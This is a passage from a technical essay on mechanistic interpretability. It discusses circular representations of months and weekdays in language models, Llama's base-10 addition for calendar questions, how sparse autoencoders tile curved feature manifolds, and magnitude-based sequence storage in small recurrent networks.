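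If every pair of different days appeared together equally often, the three strengths would be equal and the seven days would all be the same distance apart, as they would be with seven perpendicular directions. So a representation can fall between a circle and seven separate directions. In the example, the other 39% of the variation lies outside the main circle and helps to tell the days apart.

Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from statistics for English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order because other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", which helps to place both months. The proof covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match activations in larger language models.

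In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and restore lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and the directions for the months formed a circle. The reference features were known exactly, because each was the presence of one of 10,000 words. Compression favours similar directions for words that occur together, because one word then helps to restore the other, as "December" does for "Christmas".

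The circle depended on how much the network had to compress. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the month circle also disappeared as the number of dimensions grew.

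Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "January". Correlations in the data can cause a group of these features to form a circle. A value-coding feature records a quantity that the network calculates with, such as the sine or cosine of an angle. In a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock), circles appeared even though the inputs had no such correlations. The network was 94% accurate when only the value-coding directions were kept, and 3% accurate when they were removed.

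This makes it less puzzling that seven separate states lie on a circle. Each day could be a presence-coding feature, with the order coming from the training text. But both studies focus on months, and neither rules out that a large language model also learns to use the circle that results from that text. The edits by Engels and colleagues show that at least two models use the circle to determine the day.

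### What a reference for weekdays should allow

A fair reference must specify a token and a layer. For the word "Monday" in an early layer, the evidence favours one yes-or-no feature for each of the seven days. When the model is about to answer with a day, its probabilities for the seven days are a better reference than a single correct label, because a faithful dictionary may also represent neighbouring days to which the model assigns some probability.

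The reference should accept either one latent per day or a group of latents that together identify the day. It should not require perpendicular directions, because the directions for neighbouring days can overlap. A separate test should check the order of the week by comparing distances between the days in the group's reconstruction.

The evaluation must also allow a latent's strength to vary. If researchers set its firing threshold using sentences that state the day with certainty, a faithful "Monday" latent might fall below the threshold on "sometimes on Monday". The weaker activation would correctly reflect the uncertainty but count as a miss against the reference.

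The hour should be a separate feature, not a position between two days. A high score against a continuous ring would not justify combining them. Suppose the reference angle advanced steadily through the week, while a dictionary recorded only the day and placed every hour at that day's midpoint. The dictionary would still explain

[sin(π/7) / (π/7)]² = 0.93

of the variation in the circle's two coordinates. Seven separate states can therefore look almost like a continuous ring in a regression, and researchers need interventions between the days to distinguish them.

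## Llama answers calendar questions with base-10 addition

The evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A circle seems the obvious reference for such questions because months and weekdays lie on circles in a language model's activations. A model could use the circle of months to answer the same question by starting at August and rotating half a turn to February, and small networks trained on modular addition do add by rotation.

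### Networks that add by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right.

The researchers found that it turned each input a into the sine and cosine of an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. It used five values of k. Adding 113 to a number turns each angle through a whole number of circles, so the wrapping happens automatically. To add two angles, the network used the identities

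cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and then scored each possible answer c by adding up cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Removing these frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

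Even small networks can use different methods on inputs arranged in a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, that starts from the same circle. Its opening example, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), is the August question. With twelve numbers spaced 30° apart, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle at 210°, and finds the answer for which half the angle falls on the line through that midpoint and the circle's center.

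The Pizza fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. Networks compensate by using several circles. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network without learned attention and found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Researchers can also miss a simple periodic method by looking for the wrong periods. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with the frequencies suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by representing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks use only a few frequencies when analysed in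 terms of these exponents.

### Errors after December

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with ordinary sums such as "6+8=". When the number added was no larger than one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

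They also tried numbers up to two full cycles and grouped the questions by the sum of the two inputs, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0.

| Sum of the two inputs | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so passing December should make no difference. The errors suggest that the model treats January as the start of a sequence.

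This is only a hint, because the difficulty depends on the model or the wording. With the prompt that Engels and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B correctly answered almost all of the 144 month questions, and 78 of them run past December.

### Finding where the model combines August and six

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where Llama stores each part of the question. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method because earlier ones assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search instead looks for a subspace, which can span many neurons.

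The method starts with a hypothesis about the variables in the calculation, such as the starting month and the number of months to add. It then swaps part of an activation between two prompts. If h₁ is the activation on the prompt being edited and h₂ is the activation on the other prompt, the edited activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so the edit replaces h₁'s coordinates inside the subspace with those of h₂ and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged.

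Training adjusts R, but not the network, until the swaps have the effect the hypothesis predicts. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. The researchers measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, on 512 held-out pairs of prompts. They used only prompts that Llama had answered correctly, and subspaces of at most 16 dimensions, out of the activation's 4,096.

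On the August question, the number six reaches the final position of the prompt at about layer 15, and August follows by about layer 18. The MLP in layer 18 (the layer's block of neurons) combines them. Just before this MLP, the researchers could swap the starting month with 93% accuracy and the number to add with 98% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now swap the answer with 85% accuracy.

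The same change occurred for weekdays and hours, with accuracies of 94–99% at these points. It also occurred for ordinary addition, although swapping one of the two numbers worked only 62–64% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle of starting months at the month's own token throughout the network, but they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the final position until layers 22–25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. Their probe searched only the five directions along which the activations varied most, so it could have missed a faint circle at layer 18. Swaps between calendar questions and ordinary sums provide stronger evidence that the model does not add on the circle.

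### The sum is 14 before it is February

If Llama uses ordinary addition, its result for "6+8=" should also work inside a question about months. Feucht and colleagues copied that result into month prompts at layer 18, using the answer subspaces for both tasks together. As predicted, the model answered February, the second month (14 − 12 = 2). For months, these edits worked about as often as the unedited model answered comparable questions correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

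In the reverse swap, copying the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. An activation that contained only February's position on a circle could not have distinguished 14 from 2 or 26. Sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, even though both correspond to September.

This swap produced the expected sum for more than 60% of month questions and never produced a month. However, that figure includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the copied activation may leave the hundreds digit undetermined because the sums in calendar questions are too small to need one.

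The swap also shows where some of Llama's errors arise. When Llama answered a month question incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

The claim that the model adds is better supported for months than for weekdays. For weekdays, the resulting numbers were four higher than expected if Monday is 1, so the researchers treated Monday as 5. But in another experiment, described below, they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0, which would make a sum of 5 mean Thursday instead. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

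### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Llama's base-10 addition also uses circles, but with periods from the decimal system instead of the calendar. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit halfway around its circle should add 5 to the digit, and it often did. Such periods are useful for ordinary numbers because, as *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) points out, the units digit repeats every ten numbers and a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

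These periodic representations are called Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues found them by training linear probes on ordinary sums. For each period T, the probes predicted sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and also revealed circles in the activations for calendar questions.

The table shows how the August question works out on four of these circles and on the hypothetical 12-month circle. The last two columns show where sums of 2 and 4 would fall.

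| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum (14) | Sum of 2 | Sum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° | 72° |
| 12 (hypothetical) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° | 120° |

In each row, adding the angles for August and six gives the angle for 14. A 12-month circle would put 14 and 2 in the same place, but the circles with periods of 5 and 10 separate them. The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 all put 14 (February) in the same place as 4 (April), so the model needs something else, such as the circle with a period of 20, to choose the right month.

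To test whether Llama uses these circles, the researchers changed their angles at layer 18 to those of another sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across all prompts, these edits moved the answers to the intended months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that calendar questions and ordinary addition share a representation, because the probes were trained only on ordinary sums.

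However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Edits that large can push activations far outside their normal range, so they do not show that the circles have the same effect at their natural size. The edits also mostly failed on "three months after January", though they worked well on "seven months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a blog post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

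### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They used a cut-off chosen by eye to select neurons whose outputs lay largely in the answer subspace for ordinary addition. When they applied the same cut-off to months, weekdays and hours, they found only one neuron outside the 28.

They then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP. The calendar results below cover additions of up to one full cycle.

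| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | All others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

So these few neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to each of the four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, which suggests the model can also get some answers another way. The researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the additional errors in ordinary addition involved large numbers.

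The neurons form groups with the same periods as the circles. Each neuron multiplies two quantities calculated from the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. The researchers suggest that this helps the model combine the two inputs. Multiplying these quantities would also give the kind of product that the angle-addition identities require.

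Each neuron then pushes the activation in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the product. The pushes within a group add up to a point at roughly the right angle on that group's circle. For the August question, the pushes from the period-5 neurons should add up to a point at 288°.

Two neurons with a period of 2 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This helps explain why the model uses short periods. A single circle with a period of 100 has a different position for every sum from 1 to 100, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of a circle with a period of 2.

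### Why editing the circle of months changes the answer

The edits by Engels and colleagues show that the models read the starting day or month from its circle. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, because rotation around the circle and ordinary addition predict the same result. Suppose an edit changes August to September in a question that adds six months. If the model rotates around the 12-month circle, it goes from 270° to 450°, which is the same as 90°, or March. If it uses ordinary addition, it reads September as 9 and calculates 9 + 6 = 15, which is also March.

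Engels and colleagues also found that their edits had no effect once the model had copied the day or month to the final position, at layers 15–17. Llama 3.1 8B does the addition just after these layers.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by editing the circle of weekday answers at layer 28. This fits the sequence too, because the model has converted the sum back into a day by that layer.

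### What a dictionary should find at layer 18

From these results, we would expect a faithful dictionary for the final position just after the layer-18 MLP to have latents for properties of the sum, such as its last digit, and no 12-month circle. Feucht and colleagues did not train a dictionary, but we can work out how one would score.

Suppose a dictionary is judged on the 144 questions that add between one and twelve months to any starting month, with the twelve possible answers as the reference features. If the dictionary has one latent for each possible last digit of the sum and one for each possible tens digit, these latents together identify the sum, and therefore the month.

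Six questions reach July with a sum of 7, and six with a sum of 19. The latent for a last digit of 9 is one of the two best matches. It fires on the six questions with a sum of 19, but also on eight with a sum of 9, whose answer is September. Its F1 is

2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 8 + 6) = 0.46.

The dictionary determines every answer, but its best-match F1 averages 0.68 over the twelve months. It would score 1 against reference features for the two digits of the sum.

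A latent that fired whenever the answer was February would score perfectly against the list of months. But it would add the same direction for sums of 2 and 14, which Llama represents differently at this point. A score based only on when latents fire would miss that error.

The 12-month circle is still a suitable reference for the word "August", and for the answer at the final position from about layers 22–25. Besides position and layer, the choice of reference may also depend on the model and the question, because the method of calculation may vary with both. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B might still rotate around the circle of months, and Llama might need different variables for "four months before July".

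## Dictionaries trained on features that are not single directions

Correcting the list of features doesn't solve every problem with circular features, such as those for months, weekdays and digits. An SAE can only add up single directions, so it has to build a circle out of several latents, and there are many ways to do this.

### Capturing a manifold or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for manifolds in general. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for one concept lie, such as a ring of weekdays or a curve of temperatures. They model an activation as

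x = Σᵢ mᵢ

where the sum runs over the few manifolds active on an input and mᵢ is a point on manifold i. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the usual assumption of one direction per feature. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy the model. They use it to define their terms precisely before turning to a language model.

The number of directions a manifold needs depends on the dimension of the flat space that contains it. A circle needs two directions because it lies in a plane, even though a single angle gives the position on it. A sphere needs three, and the torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in the experiments needs four.

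An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents, no larger than this number, reconstructs every point on it. If the SAE uses different latents for different regions, it tiles the manifold. One form of tiling is shattering, in which the latents divide the manifold into regions with little overlap and only one or a few fire at each point. Another is dilution, in which many redundant latents fire at each point and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

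### One circle, four latents or seven

The four-latent dictionary from the earlier weekday example represents a circle of radius 1 with one latent for each half of each axis, because activations can't be negative. Another dictionary could cover the same circle with seven latents at equal angles, one for each weekday.

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every point exactly, because any point on the circle is a weighted sum of the two nearest directions, with non-negative weights. They differ in their sparsity penalty and in how well individual latents match the days.

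| | Four latents | Seven latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a day | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Average penalty over the seven days | 1.27λ | 1.00λ |
| Average penalty over the whole circle | 1.27λ | 1.07λ |
| Average best-match F1 against the seven days | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The penalty favours the seven tiles even if the activations fill the whole circle. With n evenly spaced latents, the average penalty is λ tan(π/n) / (π/n), which falls towards λ as n grows. An SAE with spare latents can therefore always lower its penalty by dividing the circle more finely.

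Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version of this. If a feature's activations are spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, adding another direction can lower the training loss even when the dictionary already has enough directions to span the feature. The proof covers SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, but not those that keep only the k largest latents.

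Those SAEs can have a different reason to tile. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and size t, but only k latents can fire for it, with k less than d. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

With one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of latents needed for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. Once the number of active latents, k, reaches the feature's dimension, d, the dictionary needs only d latents, provided their coefficients can be negative.

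### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold fits in a flat space of k dimensions, and k of the dictionary's latents span exactly that space. Let μ be the highest cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary, ignoring its sign. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with a small error, then those k latents can reconstruct it by themselves with an error of the same order. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for the four-dimensional torus.

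These conditions are demanding because the theorem assumes that suitable latents already exist, and its limit on their similarity excludes tiling. Neighbouring latents in the seven-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.62, above the limit of 1/3, and at most two directions in a plane can satisfy that limit. The four-latent dictionary also violates it, because its opposite latents lie on the same line.

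The proof also replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealised procedure that selects latents one at a time. So a trained SAE could have the right directions and still not use them consistently. The theorem shows that a dictionary without redundant latents can capture a manifold, but not that training will produce such a dictionary.

### Three regimes on artificial data

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues created activations from known manifolds. They used six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points on four of the 48 manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

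For each manifold, they selected the latents whose directions best explained it and measured what fraction of its variation those latents reconstructed. A fraction near 1, using only as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, would indicate that the latents had captured the manifold.

When few latents could be active at once, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. At intermediate settings, small groups of latents each spanned a single manifold. When many could be active, several redundant latents fired at each point and each latent became less specific.

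Capture scores peaked at about four active latents, which is too few for complete capture. The eight kinds of shape need an average of about 2.6 dimensions each, so a sum of four shapes needs about ten active latents. Groups of latents that fired together matched the manifolds most clearly with 8 to 16 active latents, so the best setting depends on the measure of success.

### Grouping latents by how they fire

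On a real network, researchers don't know which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups with an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i fires and −1 when it is silent. The model assigns each firing pattern a probability proportional to

exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together after controlling for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The couplings therefore separate direct relationships from indirect ones. If two latents are correlated only because each often fires with a third, the coupling between them would be zero.

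The latents in a captured group should have positive couplings, because they all fire together. Those in a shattered group should have negative couplings, because only one latent fires in each region, and those in a diluted group should have a mixture. The researchers then clustered latents with strong couplings of either sign. On the artificial data, the clusters matched the true manifolds, and reconstructions from each cluster had the right shape.

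The signs of the couplings are harder to interpret when activations can't be negative. In the four-latent circle, adjacent latents often fire together but opposite latents never do. This compact group would therefore have both positive and negative couplings, as a diluted group does, and only its small size would distinguish it from one.

### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. They examined nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, the year and the day of the week. As they added latents to the group for a concept, the share of variance explained kept rising even when the group had many more latents than the concept had dimensions. Individual latents responded to only part of a concept's range, and these parts overlapped. They concluded that current SAEs are in the diluted regime.

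Whether this is a fault depends on the variables that Llama uses. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and other latents for the decade. If the correct reference is the helix that the researchers say the years lie on, these latents look like fragments of it. But language models represent ordinary numbers by their decimal digits. If Llama does the same with years, the latents may describe its variables correctly, and the helix may be the shape that those variables form together.

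The SAEs had latents selective for individual weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that Llama has seven separate states for days it has read. If so, a latent for Monday likewise represents a complete state rather than a fragment of a ring.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the shapes affect the model's output. They moved activations in small steps between the average positions for different values of a concept. Along the temperature curve, for example, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly. This is evidence that Llama uses information about temperature in that part of activation space, but it doesn't show that the curve is a single feature, because several simpler features could also change gradually along the path.

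The researchers compared five ways of grouping latents from the Llama SAEs, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate them. However, the comparison used only nine latents, which the researchers had selected using labels.

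Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that seems to track uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text, although showing that Llama uses it would require an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

### Can shape explain the known weaknesses of SAEs?

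Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from treating features as directions, not from a failure of the SAEs themselves. They apply this argument to the findings that SAEs learn different latents on different training runs, that editing a single latent is often ineffective, and that automated methods struggle to explain what latents mean. In an appendix, they claim more cautiously that tiling can partly explain many problems with SAEs.

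#### Different latents on different runs

Many sets of directions can describe the same circle equally well, so two good dictionaries could contain different latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of SAEs with different designs and settings matched poorly, but that the SAEs' activations agreed closely when compared only on inputs from a particular manifold.

This result fits their explanation, but we would also expect it from any two SAEs that reconstruct those inputs well, because both must preserve how the inputs are arranged. The comparison also mixed different designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random starting point.

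A feature's shape can explain only a limited amount of disagreement between dictionaries. If two dictionaries each cover the same circle with seven evenly spaced latents, every latent in one has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent in the other. If each dictionary instead spans the same k-dimensional space with k perpendicular latents, each latent's best match has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 1/√k, which is 0.71 for a plane and 0.5 for four dimensions. Matches much weaker than these need another explanation, such as poor training.

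#### Weak edits

The seven-latent circle shows how editing one latent can fail. Suppose the activation is at Monday and we add Tuesday's latent at full strength. The result lies at an angle halfway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Adding more of Tuesday's latent pushes the activation further out, but it never reaches Tuesday's angle. To move the activation to Tuesday, we also have to switch off Monday's latent.

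If editing one latent fails because the feature is not a single direction, editing the whole group of latents should work. Some support comes from Engels and colleagues, who changed Mistral's answers by moving activations within a plane they had found from a cluster of latents. If the group edit also fails, the latents may describe something the model doesn't use, or later layers may undo the edit.

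#### Poor explanations

This is the least convincing of the three claims, because shattering should make latents easier to explain. Automated methods usually have a language model describe the inputs that activate a latent, and a small tile of a manifold can be easier to describe than the whole manifold. For example, seven latents could cover the days of the week, each with a good explanation such as "fires on Monday".

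Dilution could make latents harder to explain, because a latent may cover an awkward part of a shape and share that shape with many others. But a latent that represents nothing meaningful would also be hard to explain. Researchers could distinguish these cases by checking whether poorly explained latents become easier to describe as a group, and whether this happens more often than with randomly chosen groups.

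Curved features can't explain every weakness in any case, because SAEs also miss many planted features when each one is a single direction.

### Dictionaries with multi-dimensional entries

Another response is to change the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry a block of several directions. Its block-sparse featurizers compute a short vector of coordinates for each block and keep only the blocks with the longest vectors. The vector's length measures how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates give the concept's position on the manifold. Coordinates can be negative, so a block of two directions can represent a whole circle.

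On artificial sums of known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. This comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage because Fel and colleagues treat it as a dictionary with one direction per block. One direction can explain at most half of the variation around a circle, however well the other latents explain the rest. A fairer comparison would let the SAE use a group of latents for each manifold.

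Fel and colleagues also tested two existing designs with multi-dimensional entries. SMixAE explained 71% of each contribution, and a mixture model called MFA explained 38%. MFA models each activation as coming from one component, but these activations were sums of several. MFA's score rose to 88% when the researchers added its components together, and SMixAE's rose to 85% when they allowed negative coordinates and selected whole blocks.

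For real networks, where the true manifolds are unknown, they measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. With blocks, it takes fewer bits to specify which entries are active. Choosing 4 latents from 512 takes about 31 bits, while choosing 2 blocks from 256 takes about 15, although both choices activate four directions. The total also includes the bits for the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

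Fel and colleagues also examined a well-studied group of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network. Each latent of an SAE trained on the network responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered all of them. They call the SAE's many latents an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. But each of the network's own neurons also responds to a narrow range of orientations. A dictionary of such narrow latents may therefore be a reasonable description of what individual neurons compute, while the block describes the shape that the neurons form together.

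Dalili and Mahdavi applied a similar idea to language models. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 latents from a standard SAE and 8 groups from their own dictionary that responded to month names. The most important of these groups contained all twelve months in order around a ring. On GPT-2, their dictionary showed less absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

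Giving a dictionary entry more dimensions does not necessarily make it more faithful to the network. A two-dimensional block could combine two unrelated features that often occur together, so researchers still need to test whether it splits into simpler parts. Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks suit language as well as they suit images. They recommend choosing a dictionary that matches the geometry of the network's representations, but this requires some knowledge of that geometry before training the dictionary.

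### Storing position by magnitude

Using blocks still means assuming that each feature has its own flat subspace. The small recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* violate this assumption by storing several tokens in the same subspace at different magnitudes, like the layers of an onion.

The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which gates control how much each new token changes a single stored vector. Each network received up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a signal to repeat them. While repeating them, it received each token it had just produced as its next input. Networks with vectors of 48 to 1,024 dimensions each repeated at least 95% of sequences without an error.

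The researchers first looked for a separate subspace for each position with a version of distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues later used on calendar questions. They tested each subspace by copying its values from one sequence to another and checking whether the network repeated the intended tokens. This worked only in the larger networks. They then looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens, and this worked in medium-sized networks but not in the smallest.

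In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each new token entered the vector at a different scale. This suggested another edit. To replace token a at position j with token b, the researchers changed the network's vector h to

h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are learned vectors for the two tokens, sⱼ is a learned scale for the position, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The scale follows a formula whose main part grows or shrinks exponentially with j. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

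| Dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first row is a harder test, because those edits changed about half the positions at once, while the others changed one token at a time. But the pair edits also failed in the two smallest networks. The learned scales matter, because the magnitude edits were only 21% accurate when the researchers fixed the main scaling parameters instead of learning them.

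The high scores in the bottom row don't show that every network uses magnitude, because magnitude edits also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. The researchers suggest that these edits can imitate the larger networks' gates, which also close in order. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a broader reason for caution. In one of its experiments, flexible non-linear edits had near-perfect success throughout a network's training, while the success of linear edits followed the network's performance more closely. The case for magnitude storage in the smallest GRUs therefore rests on the failure of linear edits and the behaviour of the gates, as well as the success of magnitude edits.

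Size is not the only cause, because equally small networks used linear subspaces when the researchers trained them without feeding back their outputs during repetition. A network that receives each token it outputs can remove that token from the vector and uncover the next one. The method therefore works only for sequences that the network reads out in order or in reverse. The researchers did not test whether transformers use it.

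*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists the GRU result as a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear. Some evidence suggests that magnitude also matters in transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that an activation's magnitude may encode how deeply a word is nested in a sentence's grammar. In that case, the magnitude would store one variable rather than several tokens on top of each other.

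### What a sparse dictionary would find in an onion

Suppose a network represents the tokens A and B as perpendicular directions. It stores a sequence of three tokens by adding their directions, with the first scaled by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes the vector (1.01, 0.10). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs A because that component is largest, then subtracts 1 from it to leave (0.01, 0.10). It then outputs B, subtracts 0.1 from that component, and outputs the final A.

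An SAE with one latent for A and one for B could reconstruct all eight possible sequences exactly. The digits of the A latent's activation show where A occurs, so 1.01 means that A is in the first and third positions. But scoring methods usually check only whether an activation exceeds a threshold. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the A latent's best possible scores are as follows.

| Reference feature | Best F1 of the A latent |
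|---|---|
| First token is A | 1.00 |
| Second token is A | 0.80 |
| Third token is A | 0.73 |

A latent that always fired would score 0.67 on each feature. The dictionary would therefore appear to represent the first token well and the third hardly at all, although its activations determine the whole sequence.

Reconstruction error could mislead researchers in the opposite way. The first token accounts for 99% of the variance, so an SAE could lose the other two and still score very well. The sparsity penalty adds to this risk because it shrinks activations, and even a small reduction can exceed the 0.01 that encodes the third token.

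The trained GRUs are less regular than this example. The magnitude edits use a different scale for each entry of the vector, so a token's direction may shift slightly with its position. That shift could help an SAE separate the positions.

Grouping the latents or giving them blocks would not help in the example, because A and B already span the whole plane. A more flexible probe may not help either. On the 64-dimensional GRUs, a linear probe and a multi-layer probe that predicted all the tokens at once both failed, even though the networks repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. The probes that worked removed each token from the vector before reading the next.

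## How to tell a wrong reference from a failed dictionary

A low score against a list of reference features, such as a best-match F1 of 0.5, can have any of several causes. The list may include a variable that the network does not store linearly, as with disc colours in Othello, or one that it stores only at another token or layer, as with the circle of months. The dictionary may have spread a correct variable over many latents, or it may be bad.

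Four tests help separate the causes. They are best run in the order below, because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

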